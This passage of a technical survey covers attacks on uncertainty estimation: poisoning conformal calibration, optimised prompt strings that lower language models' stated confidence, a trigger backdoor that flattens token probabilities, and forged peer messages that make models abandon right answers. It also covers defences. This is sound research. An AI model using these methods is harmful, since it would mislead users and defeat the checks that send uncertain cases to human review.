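CAS was at a disadvantage because it had about a tenth of the copies it needs. The one-copy method returned about an eighth as many labels as the Lipschitz-bounded network at three times the budget. It also gave smaller sets on CIFAR-10 in Zargarbashi and colleagues' own comparison, where it used a large pretrained vision transformer. Some of that lead probably comes from the better network, but being able to use any network is an advantage of smoothing. The Lipschitz method requires a specially trained network and covers only Euclidean perturbations, but it gives the same set every time and doesn't depend on keeping the noise unpredictable.

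### Calibrating with attacked images

A simpler idea is for the defender to attack the calibration images too. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, study this approach when the defender doesn't know the strength of the real attack. A stronger attack on the calibration images raises the threshold, which raises coverage. If the attacks are weak and the network's probabilities change smoothly, coverage should stay within a chosen band around the target for a continuous range of test attack strengths.

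The table shows coverage for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with a 90% target. Qian and Xing attacked the calibration images with FGSM at 8/255 and varied the strength of the attack in training and testing.

| Training attack | Coverage, test 2/255 | Coverage, test 8/255 | Coverage, test 14/255 | Set size, test 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 7.97 |
| 4/255 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.38 |
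| 8/255 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.71 |
| 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.11 |

Without adversarial training, coverage fell by about 0.65 percentage points for each 1/255 increase in attack strength, so it stayed between 88% and 92% for test attacks from 4/255 to 10/255. The paper's formula gives half the range of a direct calculation because the proof counts the difference between the calibration and test attack strengths twice. The prediction sets were nearly useless anyway, because they contained about eight of the ten labels.

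Adversarial training made the sets much smaller, but the last row contradicts the theory. There the weakest attack lowered coverage the most, so an attacker could cut it to 70.7% by using a smaller perturbation. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, so the network may have learned to predict the label from the perturbation, which is harder when the perturbation is faint. That would also explain the suspiciously small sets at 8/255. Qian and Xing tested only FGSM, so the coverage they measured may not hold under PGD. Robust conformal prediction avoids both problems because its guarantee covers every perturbation within the budget, weak or strong.

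### Poisoned calibration data

An attacker who can change the calibration data can move the threshold for every future input. In the nine-score example, the threshold is the eighth score, 0.70. The seventh is 0.41 and the ninth is 0.85. If an attacker alters the highest-scoring example to lower its score to 0.30, the eighth score becomes 0.41. A label then needs a probability of at least 59% to be included, and the foggy image gets an empty set. If the attacker instead raises the lowest score to 0.99, the threshold becomes 0.85 and the foggy image gets all three labels.

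Larger calibration sets limit the damage. Changing 10 of 999 scores moves the threshold by at most ten ranks, so an 80% target still gives at least 79% coverage. With a 99% target, coverage could fall as low as 98%, which would double the error rate. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* corrects for the worst shift an attacker could cause by perturbing a limited number of calibration inputs.

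These limits concern average coverage, but an attacker may care about particular inputs. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presented the first poisoning attacks designed to change the prediction sets of chosen examples. The attacks manipulated uncertainty more effectively than ordinary poisoning, and existing defences did not stop them.

Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, protect individual prediction sets by voting. They split the training data into parts, train a classifier on each part, and score a label by the share of classifiers that choose it. They also split the calibration data, compute a prediction set from each part, and keep the labels that enough sets contain. With five calibration parts and a 90% target, a label must appear in at least four sets.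 If all five contain it, an attacker has to corrupt two parts to remove it. Adding or deleting a record affects only one part, because a fixed function of the input assigns each record to a part. However, each classifier and threshold relies on less data.

When several hospitals calibrate a model together, some of them may send false scores. *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) bounds the resulting loss of coverage and estimates how many participants are malicious.

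*When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) shows that discarding suspicious calibration examples can lower coverage even when nobody has tampered with the data. Genuine but difficult examples often look suspicious. Removing the two highest of the nine scores would lower the threshold from 0.70 to 0.41.

Accidental contamination can be less dangerous than an attack. In a search for new particles, stray signal events in the background sample usually have high scores, which makes the test more conservative. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) found that 5% contamination lowered a test's false-alarm rate from the intended 5% to 0.9%. An attacker can remove this protection by adding low scores instead.

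### What the robust guarantee leaves out

The robust guarantee doesn't apply to changes larger than its perturbation budget. Fog, a rotated camera or a sticker on a road sign can change an image by far more than a budget of 0.25 in Euclidean length, even if a person still recognises everything in it.

Attacks on some systems are better described by which features the attacker can change than by a distance. Someone attacking a computer network can change certain features of the traffic, such as its timing, by large amounts, but has little control over others. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) therefore computes the score only from quantities that these changes don't affect, so coverage stays the same however large the changes are. However, the detector has to ignore any useful information in the features the attacker can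 change, and the guarantee fails if the attacker controls more features than the defender assumed.

Like the ordinary guarantee, the robust one is an average over inputs, so an attacker can target a car's night images or one group of patients without violating it. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports a collapse in coverage for a targeted subgroup that the average hid, caused by wrong answers from other AI models rather than by altered images. Separate thresholds for each group can help here too, but robust thresholds need more calibration examples than ordinary ones. For the one-copy method with σ = 0.5 and a 90% guarantee, each group needs at least 26 examples at ε = 0.25 and about 370 at ε = 0.75.

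## How easily can a language model's confidence be manipulated?

The attacks described so far change pixels, sensor readings, training records or calibration data. With a language model, an attacker can also reword a question or add text that the model reads alongside it. The effect on the model's confidence depends partly on how the system measures confidence.

### Token probabilities, stated confidence and semantic entropy

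A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" form a predictive distribution like an image classifier's. Users of many commercial models cannot see these probabilities. The probabilities are also hard to interpret for free text, because the model splits probability among the many ways to phrase the same answer.

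*Stated confidence*, which papers often call verbal confidence, is a percentage the model gives when the user asks for one along with an answer. Obtaining it requires only the model's text output. The model generates the percentage like any other text, so it may not match the token probabilities or the real chance that the answer is right.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Semantic entropy* measures this agreement by meaning, not by wording. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) computes it like this:

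1. Sample five answers to the same prompt.
2. Group them by meaning. A smaller model judges whether one answer implies another, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups' shares.

Suppose a user asks a language model which drug reverses an opioid overdose and samples four answers: "Naloxone", "It's naloxone", "The drug is naloxone" and "Flumazenil". All four strings differ, so their entropy is 2 bits. The answers have only two distinct meanings, with shares of 3/4 and 1/4, so their semantic entropy is 0.81 bits. If all four answers meant naloxone, the semantic entropy would be zero.

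Semantic entropy would also be zero if all four answers meant flumazenil, which is wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* measured this weakness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A random right answer had lower semantic entropy than a random wrong one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models learn the misconceptions from people and repeat them consistently. Semantic entropy can also be high when every answer is correct. A model asked to name a drug that lowers blood pressure could give four different correct answers, for an entropy of 2 bits. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) examines such questions.

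### How well calibrated are recent models?

Stated confidence is often far too high. In one test from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 of 123 answers a confidence of at least 90%. These answers averaged 98% confidence, but only 81% were right. Four of the other five answers were wrong, so low confidence was informative. But deferring every answer below 90% would have caught only 4 of the 26 errors, much as several models in RadLE 2.0 abstained too rarely. Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated.

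*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares 24 methods that need only a model's text output. The table shows some of its results on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The last three columns give the expected calibration error.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence stated once | Stated confidence, five samples combined | Semantic entropy |
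|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26% | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-30B | 35% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56% | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5-mini | 62% | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

Semantic entropy is not a probability, so its calibration error also depends on how the researchers converted it into one. The AUC avoids this problem because it depends only on how answers are ranked by confidence. Here it is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one. Across three data sets and all four models, it averaged 72% for confidence stated once, 76% for semantic entropy and 81% for the combined samples.

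The difficulty of the questions matters as much as the method. On CoQA, a set of easier questions about short passages, GPT-5-mini was right 96% of the time, and its stated confidence had a calibration error of only 0.01. A model that always states about 95% confidence will look well calibrated on easy questions but poorly calibrated on hard ones.

Stated confidence may also fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports an AUC of 52% for the stated confidence of Llama-3.3-70B, barely better than guessing, and 75% for semantic entropy. Counting how many of five samples agreed did just as well.

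Sampling has become less informative for models trained to reason at length before answering. Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, tested four of these, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and found them over-confident. Asking for a confidence score was never significantly better calibrated than asking the question ten times and counting the most common answer. They blame reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. In their idealised account, training multiplies the original probability of each line of reasoning by

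exp(reward / β)

and rescales the results to sum to one. A small β lets training move the model further from where it started. Suppose a model originally gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the first earns a reward that is higher by 1. With β = 1, the first answer's probability rises to 80%, and with β = 0.25 it rises to 99%. Ten samples would then nearly always agree, even on a question where the favoured answer is wrong. Biéchy and colleagues partly reversed this by disguising the questions with tricks from jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), such as drawing one word in text characters. The best version reduced the calibration error by 16% on average.

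Some models are better calibrated at their highest confidence level than they are overall. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found no model well calibrated overall on a proof task. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an average error of 0.12. At the highest confidence level, however, GPT-5.2's error was only 0.008, while Gemini's was 0.12. A system that acts only on the most confident answers could therefore rely on GPT-5.2 much more than on Gemini.

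The evidence on token probabilities is older and mixed. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (Zeng, Jin et al., 2024) cites one study that found that large models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in the right format, and another that found that models favour particular option letters.

### Rewording the prompt

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower the stated confidence of Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, which are both old models now. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of medical exam questions, and StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning.

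The attacks need only the model's text output. One deletes each word in turn to measure how much the stated confidence changes, then replaces the most influential words with synonyms. The other substitutes, swaps or removes words at random and searches for versions that lower the confidence. Both are meant to keep the meaning similar. The table shows averages over both models, all three data sets and four ways of asking for confidence.

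| Attack on the question | Average drop in confidence | Questions with a drop | Average drop on those questions | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms for influential words | 5.8 points | 29% | 18.5 points | 22% | 35% |
| Random word changes | 7.6 points | 43% | 17.6 points | 42% | 74% |

Confidence stayed the same on most questions, but a drop of 18 points is enough to take an answer with 90% confidence below an 80% threshold. The attacks also changed many answers, so tracking accuracy could reveal them, unlike attacks that leave every label unchanged. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since removing a word can turn a question into a different one.

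Attacks lowered confidence most easily when it was already low. Asking the model to rate each step of its reasoning produced much lower scores than asking for one number, and those scores also fell further under attack. When Llama-3-8B rated each step on StrategyQA, an attack that included typos cut its average confidence from 84% to 61%.

Obadinma and Zhu also removed words from the questions one at a time, starting with the most influential. Even with most of a question gone, average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level, while the answers changed more and more often. This suggests that the attacks had limited effect partly because stated confidence depends so little on the question. This kind of robustness is not much use, because the confidence score hardly reacts when information is missing.

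Attackers can do more damage through the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation. Obadinma and Zhu searched for a string of words that would lower a model's confidence on any question when added to the system prompt. They started with random strings of words related to uncertainty, kept those that lowered average confidence the most, combined pairs of them and replaced some words at random. After several rounds, the best strings lowered Llama-3-8B's confidence by 10.3 points on average and by 29.5 points in the worst case, while random strings of uncertainty words lowered it by only 0.3 points. The optimised strings lowered GPT-3.5's confidence by only 1.6 points, but strings from a search for more natural sentences lowered it by 6.7 points.

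In a smaller test on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, attacks on the questions themselves lowered confidence by 4 to 7 points on average. Larger models were therefore also affected, but none of the four models tested is close to the current frontier.

The defences mostly failed. Obadinma and Zhu tried them on Llama-3-8B against the natural-sentence attack:

- **Paraphrasing** rewrites the prompt in the hope of destroying the attacker's wording. It also changed the model's confidence on 34–92% of prompts that nobody had attacked.
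- **SmoothLLM** makes random changes to the prompt. It altered the confidence on at least 71% of unattacked prompts.
- **A perplexity filter** looks for improbable text, and **LLM-Guard** screens prompts for attacks. In most cases both missed the majority of the attacked prompts that had lowered confidence.

All these attacks lower confidence. Obadinma and Zhu did not try to raise it, because the models already reported such high confidence that there was little room to increase it. They also found that directly asking a model to change how confident it sounds caused very large shifts, so someone who can insert text into a prompt may not need an optimised attack.

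### A backdoor that flattens the probabilities

Token probabilities are harder to change by asking the model, but someone who fine-tunes it can change them directly. Zeng and colleagues consider an attacker who downloads an open model, trains a backdoor into it and passes it on. When the trigger appears in the prompt, the model becomes very uncertain but still picks the same answer.

They first record the model's own answers to 2,000 multiple-choice questions and add the trigger to half of the data. Training then minimises

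λ · KL(U ‖ P) + cross-entropy on the recorded answer

The first term applies only to questions with the trigger. It pulls the model's probabilities P towards U, which gives every option the same probability, and λ sets the strength of this pull. The second term keeps the original answer the most probable. The backdoor resembles the Mirage attack, except that it responds to a trigger, while Mirage targets a group of inputs.

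Each question has six options, including "I don't know" and "none of the above". Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 90% and each other option 2%, for an entropy of 0.70 bits. If training changes these probabilities to 20% and 16%, the model still chooses the same answer, but the entropy rises to 2.58 bits, almost the maximum for six options. A system that defers uncertain cases would now defer this question.

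Zeng and colleagues tested three kinds of trigger: a short inserted string, a rewrite of the prompt in Shakespearean style, and a change from "Answer:" to "The answer is", which an ordinary user could easily type by accident. They measured how often each trigger increased a question's entropy and how often it enlarged the conformal prediction set, and reported the lower of the two rates. With the inserted string, the reported rate was 100% for Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and 97.2% for Yi-34B. These rates measure how often uncertainty rose but not by how much, since any increase in entropy counts.

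The researchers had trained the backdoor on general questions, but it mostly worked on questions from the US medical licensing examination too. Mistral-7B was the exception, with a success rate of 57.2% on these questions, or 76.8% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Defence on Mistral-7B | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on 2,000 clean questions | 100% |
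| Removing improbable words from the prompt | 98% |
| Pruning the 20% of weights closest to zero | 76.8% |

Fine-tuning on clean questions probably failed because none of them contained the trigger, so nothing in the data pushed the model to unlearn its response.

Zeng and colleagues only tested attacks that raise uncertainty. The same training objective could also hide doubtful cases if its target put nearly all the probability on the model's answer. They also limited the attack to multiple-choice questions. In open-ended writing, it is unclear how uncertain a model should be, since varied answers can reflect creativity.

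Someone with access to a model's internal activations can change the confidence it states without fine-tuning it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that one direction in a model's activations represents how likely the model is to be right, and another, nearly perpendicular direction (cosine similarity below 0.04) represents the confidence it states. Adding a vector to the activations raised or lowered the stated confidence, and the effect carried over to other data sets. The paper uses this technique to make models report their internal estimate more faithfully, but a dishonest operator could use it to make a model sound sure of an answer when its internal estimate is low.

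### Peers who agree on a wrong answer

In some systems, several language models read each other's answers before giving their own. An attacker who controls those answers can change a model's confidence without altering its weights or the question.

In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su first had four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer science questions and TruthfulQA questions alone. They used the token probabilities to calibrate split conformal prediction with a 90% coverage target. Then they showed the models the same questions with a made-up conversation in which six messages all gave the same wrong answer.

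Coverage fell to 74%. In the researchers' illustration, the prediction set contains every option with a probability of at least 42%. A model working alone gives the right option a probability of 55%, so the set includes it. After reading its peers' messages, the model gives the right option 25% and the peers' wrong option 70%, so the set contains only the wrong option.

Hu and Su call this a *score-mechanism shift*, meaning that the model scores the answers to a question differently because the context has changed, although the question has not. Reweighting the calibration examples, a common correction when the inputs change, has no effect here because the questions are the same as before, so every weight is 1. The defender could count the conversation as part of the input, but would then need to know how often each kind of conversation occurs, which the attacker can change at any time.

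The loss of coverage can be calculated by counting how often the right answer's score crosses the threshold for inclusion in the prediction set. In one run, peer pressure pushed the right answer out of the set on 19.8% of questions and brought it in on 3.2%, so coverage fell by the difference, 16.6 percentage points. The same calculation works for any change in the scores, so it explains where the loss comes from but cannot predict its size.

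The effect depended on the peers unanimously giving a wrong answer. Coverage rose to about 94% when they gave mixed answers or all gave the right one. An attacker who controls one agent among several may therefore achieve little without also forging or suppressing the others' messages.

Coverage also fell much further on some questions than the average shows. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities and found that coverage fell from 87% to 47% on the low-confidence tenth of questions whose right answers had only just made it into the sets, while overall coverage was still 76%. An attacker can find vulnerable questions without knowing the answers. Targeting the 10% of questions with the lowest reported confidence cut coverage on them from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, which a routine check might miss. A system that asks a human only when the set contains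 several answers can act on the attacker's answer without asking anyone.

Calibrating on answers given under the same peer pressure restores 90% coverage. This lowers the probability an option needs to be included in the set from 10.3% to 0.9%, which enlarges the average set from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The system then handles 3.6% of questions without a human, compared with 44.6% before the attack. Most of this fall comes from the pressure itself, because the system handled only 9.2% of questions under attack with the old threshold. The defender also has to know which questions will come with hostile messages, and a defender who knew that could discard the messages instead.

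With a separate threshold for each model, coverage under pressure was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B and 90% for Gemma-2-9B. The two models were about equally confident when they answered alone, but pressure lowered the right answer's probability by 75 percentage points in Qwen and 15 in Gemma. Confidence before the attack is therefore a poor predictor of robustness. Before choosing a model, engineers can measure how often it abandons a right answer under pressure, which is a better predictor.

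These results come from multiple-choice questions and open models of up to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest current ones. Among the models tested, larger size did not protect against manipulation. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, was the most confident when it answered alone, but its coverage fell to 63%. It belongs to the same family as the most vulnerable small model, so the drop may have more to do with how its developers trained it than with its size. Hu and Su also inserted the messages themselves rather than breaking into a working system.

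### Would semantic entropy hold up better?

There seems to be no published attack on semantic entropy. The closest is probably *Chatter Attack* (2026), which aims to waste computation by keeping a reasoning model uncertain for longer. A model's uncertainty normally falls as it approaches its final answer. The attack counteracts this by pushing the model towards more even probabilities across the possible tokens at each step. This doesn't necessarily raise semantic entropy, because the model can vary its wording and still give the same answer.

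Lowering semantic entropy may be easier. In the overdose example, messages that unanimously recommended flumazenil could change all four samples to "flumazenil" and reduce the entropy from 0.81 bits to zero. If these messages raised the chance of that answer to 95% in each sample, all four would agree on it 81% of the time. Hu and Su did not measure semantic entropy, but under unanimous pressure Qwen2.5-7B switched its answer on about 75% of questions. Taking more samples would not help, because the same messages would influence every sample. A defender could instead sample some answers without the peers' messages and check whether they differ from the rest.

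## Do defences built for predictions also protect uncertainty?

Adversarial training teaches a network to predict the same label when someone perturbs the input. If it also kept the network's uncertainty estimates stable, engineers would hardly need a separate defence, because they could use the many adversarially trained networks that are already public. Two groups have tested whether it does and reached opposite conclusions.

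### ACE against an adversarially trained network

Galil and El-Yaniv ran ACE, their attack on the ranking of answers, against two versions of EfficientNet-B0, one with ordinary training and one trained with AdvProp. AdvProp uses adversarial examples mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary images. As before, the AURC figures are multiplied by 1,000.

| Attack | Budget ε | AURC, ordinary training | AURC, AdvProp |
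|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69.1 | 73.4 |
| White-box | 0.0005 | 291.5 | 144.7 |
| White-box | 0.005 | 553.3 | 569.9 |
| Black-box | 0.005 | 185.1 | 127.3 |
| Black-box | 0.05 | 300.9 | 295.5 |

Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that standard adversarial training brings no significant gain, but this is true only at the larger budgets. With ε = 0.005, the white-box attack brought the AdvProp network within 1% of its worst possible AURC of about 574. At the smaller budgets, AdvProp cut the damage by more than half. For example, the black-box attack with ε = 0.005 raised the AURC by 54 points instead of 116.

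They suspect that adversarial training focuses on perturbations large enough to cross the decision boundary, whereas ACE uses much smaller ones. They suggest training on ACE itself or on a range of smaller perturbation budgets. Results from one network are weak evidence either way, especially since its training was not mainly meant to make it robust.

### The uncertainty span

Ledda and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in their paper on adversarial training. They measure the *uncertainty span*, the gap between the highest and lowest entropy that an attacker can produce for one input:

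span = H(f(x + δ↑)) − H(f(x + δ↓))

Here δ↑ and δ↓ are the perturbations within the budget that raise and lower the entropy H the most. They find δ↓ with the stabilising attack from their earlier work, and δ↑ by pushing all the probabilities towards equality. They argue that every known attack on uncertainty, including ACE, is some combination of raising and lowering entropy, so a network with a small span should resist them all.

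These entropies use natural logarithms, so they are in *nats* (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The maximum entropy is 0.69 nats for two classes, 2.30 for ten and 6.91 for 1,000.

### Why adversarial training should make a network less confident

Their theorem concerns a classifier with two labels, A and B. For some input, let z be the true probability of A and α the probability that the network gives it. An attack can lower the probability of the true label by β, the *attack strength*. The argument runs as follows:

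1. If the label is A, the attack lowers its probability from α to α − β.
2. If the label is B, the attack lowers its probability from 1 − α to 1 − α − β.
3. The expected loss in adversarial training is therefore −z · ln(α − β) − (1 − z) · ln(1 − α − β).
4. Setting the derivative to zero gives α = z − β(2z − 1).

Without an attacker, β is zero and the best output is the true probability, z. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the best output is 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.74, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57 nats. An over-confidence attack then has to reduce the entropy by more to reach the same level of confidence.

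The theorem alone is not enough for under-confidence attacks, so Ledda and colleagues need another argument. With two classes, entropy is highest at the decision boundary, and an attacker can move fewer inputs there when the network is robust. In the example, an attack of strength 0.2 can move the robust network's output anywhere between 54% and 94%, so its entropy can range from 0.23 to 0.69 nats. An ordinary network that outputs 90% could be moved between 70% and 100%, which gives a range from 0 to 0.61 nats. The robust network's entropy varies less, by 0.46 nats compared with 0.61, but the attacker can push it higher. The robust network resists under-confidence attacks only if training also reduces β.

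### What the theorem assumes

The proof covers only two-class problems with unlimited data, so it addresses only aleatoric uncertainty. It makes no prediction about unfamiliar inputs, where epistemic uncertainty matters most. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe their theory as a compass for research.

The theorem also assumes that an attack moves the probability by the same amount β whatever the network outputs. Real attacks act on the logits, and near 0% or 100% a given change in the logits hardly moves the probability. Suppose instead that the attacker can shift the gap between the two logits by 1 in either direction. For z = 0.9, the same minimisation then gives an output of 96%, so adversarial training would make the network over-confident. Whether training makes a network over-confident or under-confident therefore depends on how an attack's strength varies with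 the network's confidence. The theorem does not cover this, so the evidence that robust networks are under-confident has to come from experiments.

Even where the theorem holds, the defence can make the network underconfident. The network in the example reports 74% when it should report 90%, so a system with an 80% threshold would defer the input even without an attack. An engineer could use temperature scaling to turn 74% back into 90%, but this also changes the attacked outputs from 54% to 58% and from 94% to 99.7%. The difference in entropy between them grows to 0.66 nats, which is larger than the ordinary network's.

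### Results for 23 robust networks

Ledda and colleagues tested 15 CIFAR-10 networks and 8 ImageNet networks from RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially trained models. They attacked 8,000 images from each data set with 150 steps of PGD, using a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They also computed a signed calibration error, which is positive for an under-confident network and negative for an over-confident one. Seven of the networks illustrate the range of results:

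| Network | Accuracy under label attacks | Signed error, no attack | Signed error, over-confidence attack | Signed error, under-confidence attack | Mean span (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (Addepalli, 2022) | 52% | +0.39 | +0.29 | +0.44 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 (Peng) | 71% | +0.27 | +0.19 | +0.34 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 (Gowal) | 66% | +0.09 | −0.01 | +0.17 | 0.56 |
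| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (Xu) | 64% | +0.15 | +0.04 | +0.33 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L (Liu) | 58% | +0.16 | +0.02 | +0.24 | 1.35 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (Wong) | 26% | −0.01 | −0.28 | +0.11 | 2.03 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (Engstrom) | 29% | +0.06 | −0.20 | +0.20 | 2.27 |

Without an attack, 21 of the 23 networks were under-confident, as the theorem predicts. The over-confidence attack made five of the CIFAR-10 networks and half of the ImageNet networks over-confident. One CIFAR-10 network had a span of only 0.15 nats, but Ledda and colleagues mark this result as unreliable because its architecture is known to hide gradients from attacks like PGD.

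Much of the protection seems to come from under-confidence. Across the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks, the span correlates at −0.77 with under-confidence on clean images, but only at −0.38 with accuracy under label attacks. The network with the smallest reliable span is also the most under-confident, and ranks 13th of 15 for accuracy under attack.

The classification results do not include an ordinary network, so they cannot show how much adversarial training reduced the span. The only direct comparison is for semantic segmentation, where the mean span was 2.64 nats for an ordinary network and 0.25 for a robust one, out of a maximum of 3.04. The two networks also had different architectures, which may account for some of the difference.

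An attack that pushes every pixel towards one label was supposed to remove uncertainty, but on the robust segmentation network it increased uncertainty when it failed to change the labels. Ledda and colleagues therefore combined it with the stabilising attack.

They also tried to make unfamiliar images look familiar to six of the CIFAR-10 networks. When the unfamiliar images came from ten CIFAR-100 classes, entropy separated them from familiar ones with an AUC of 82–84% before the attack. At 8/255, the AUC fell to 64–68% for five of the networks and to 35% for the sixth, the Xu network, which also has the largest span. When the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, the AUC fell less, from 60–94% to 54–91%, but a network that starts at 60% is barely better than guessing even before the attack.

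### Range and ranking

The two papers use different measures. The span is how far an attacker can move the entropy of one input, while AURC depends on the order of many inputs, so a network can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

A small span does not protect against ACE, contrary to what Ledda and colleagues argue. Dividing the logits of a two-class network by 100 moves every prediction close to 50/50 and every entropy close to 0.69 nats, so the span shrinks to almost nothing. But the division doesn't change the order of the inputs, with or without an attack, so ACE damages the AURC exactly as much as before. The effect on the ranking depends on how far an attacker can move the entropies compared with the differences between them.

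Adversarial training may well narrow the range of entropy, but ACE can still reverse the ranking of inputs by uncertainty. Which result matters more depends on how the system chooses which inputs to defer. If it defers every input above a fixed entropy, the range matters, provided that the engineer chose the threshold for that network. If it always defers the most uncertain 10% of inputs, only the ranking matters.

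### An adversarially trained network that failed

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, compared adversarial training with their own new defences. They trained Bayesian neural networks with variational inference and attacked them with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 2. One attack, a version of PGD, maximises predictive entropy. The table gives log loss (lower is better).

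| Training | Digits, no attack | Digits, entropy attack | Digits, PGD | Wine, no attack | Wine, entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.12 | 0.41 | 16.33 | 1.16 | 185.29 |
| Adversarial training | 2.82 | 3.24 | 14.90 | 1.15 | 20.43 |
| Mixture of random attacks | 0.22 | 0.43 | 2.88 | 1.12 | 1.69 |
| Learned attacks | 0.38 | 0.81 | 4.64 | 1.22 | 1.34 |

On MNIST digits, the adversarially trained network had a higher log loss under the entropy attack than the ordinary network. Most of that loss was present without the attack, as the network's log loss was already 2.82 on clean images, worse than the 2.30 it would have scored by giving every digit a probability of 10%. Since it classified 87% of clean images correctly, it must have been extremely confident in some of its wrong answers, whereas Ledda and colleagues' theorem predicts under-confidence.

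This baseline is a poor example of adversarial training, because it was trained on single-step attacks and its accuracy under PGD was 14%. The result shows that adversarial training can leave a network badly calibrated, but not that well-trained robust networks have the same problem.

The wine-quality results are more informative, because the adversarially trained network did as well as the ordinary one when neither was attacked. Under the entropy attack, its log loss was 20.4, which is about a ninth of the ordinary network's but still very high. Its typical error was 6.7 points on the quality scale. If it reported the same standard deviation for every wine, the log loss implies that this standard deviation was only about 1.1 points. The attack was designed to raise uncertainty, but it moved the predictions so far that the network ended up greatly over-confident. A perturbation of length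 2 is large for a data set with eleven measurements per wine, so smaller attacks should do less harm.

### Treating the attacker as uncertain

Ordinary adversarial training prepares for one attack, the worst that PGD can find. Arce and colleagues instead describe the attacker by a probability distribution p(x′ | x, θ) over the altered inputs x′ that a clean input x might become. Training then maximises

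E_q[ Σ E[ln p(y | x′, θ)] ] − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ))

This is the variational objective from earlier, except that the inner average is over possible attacks on each training input. If the attack distribution contains only the worst attack and q contains only one parameter setting, the method reduces to ordinary adversarial training.

Of the several attack distributions tested, one mixes different attacks with random settings. Another comes from a second network that learns to generate attacks, so the defender does not have to choose attacks in advance. Models trained on either distribution kept almost all of their accuracy on clean images when half of each training batch was clean. When the learned attacks made up the whole batch, accuracy on clean digits fell to 59%.

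Randomness seems to matter a lot. Adding noise to the single-step attack and training on half clean and half attacked images gave 67% accuracy under PGD, compared with 14% for the version without noise. Under the entropy attack, the version with noise had a log loss of 0.81, compared with 3.24 without it. These differences probably overstate the benefit because the baseline is weak.

On wine quality, the defences based on random and learned attacks kept log loss below 1.7 under the entropy attack. On digits, neither defence helped against the entropy attack, and the ordinary network's log loss of 0.41 was slightly lower than with either one. Both helped when an attack changed the label. They also had the best accuracy when Arce and colleagues mixed attacked digits with attacked pictures of clothing and rejected the most uncertain half.

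The same framework allows a defence after training, which works backwards from the input received to the clean inputs it might have come from:

p(y | x′) ≈ Σ wᵢ · p(y | xᵢ), summed over the training inputs xᵢ

The weight wᵢ is the probability that an attack on xᵢ would produce x′, scaled so that the weights sum to one. If two training images have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 90% for one and 30% for the other, the predicted probability is 78%.

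On attacked wine data, a version that also gives more weight to the parameter settings that best explain x′ had a log loss of 1.32, compared with 6.99 for a version that weights all settings equally. However, both versions reduced accuracy on clean digits to below 90%. They also need the whole training set during use and a formula for the probability of each attack, which does not exist for many realistic attacks.

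### Training on calibration attacks

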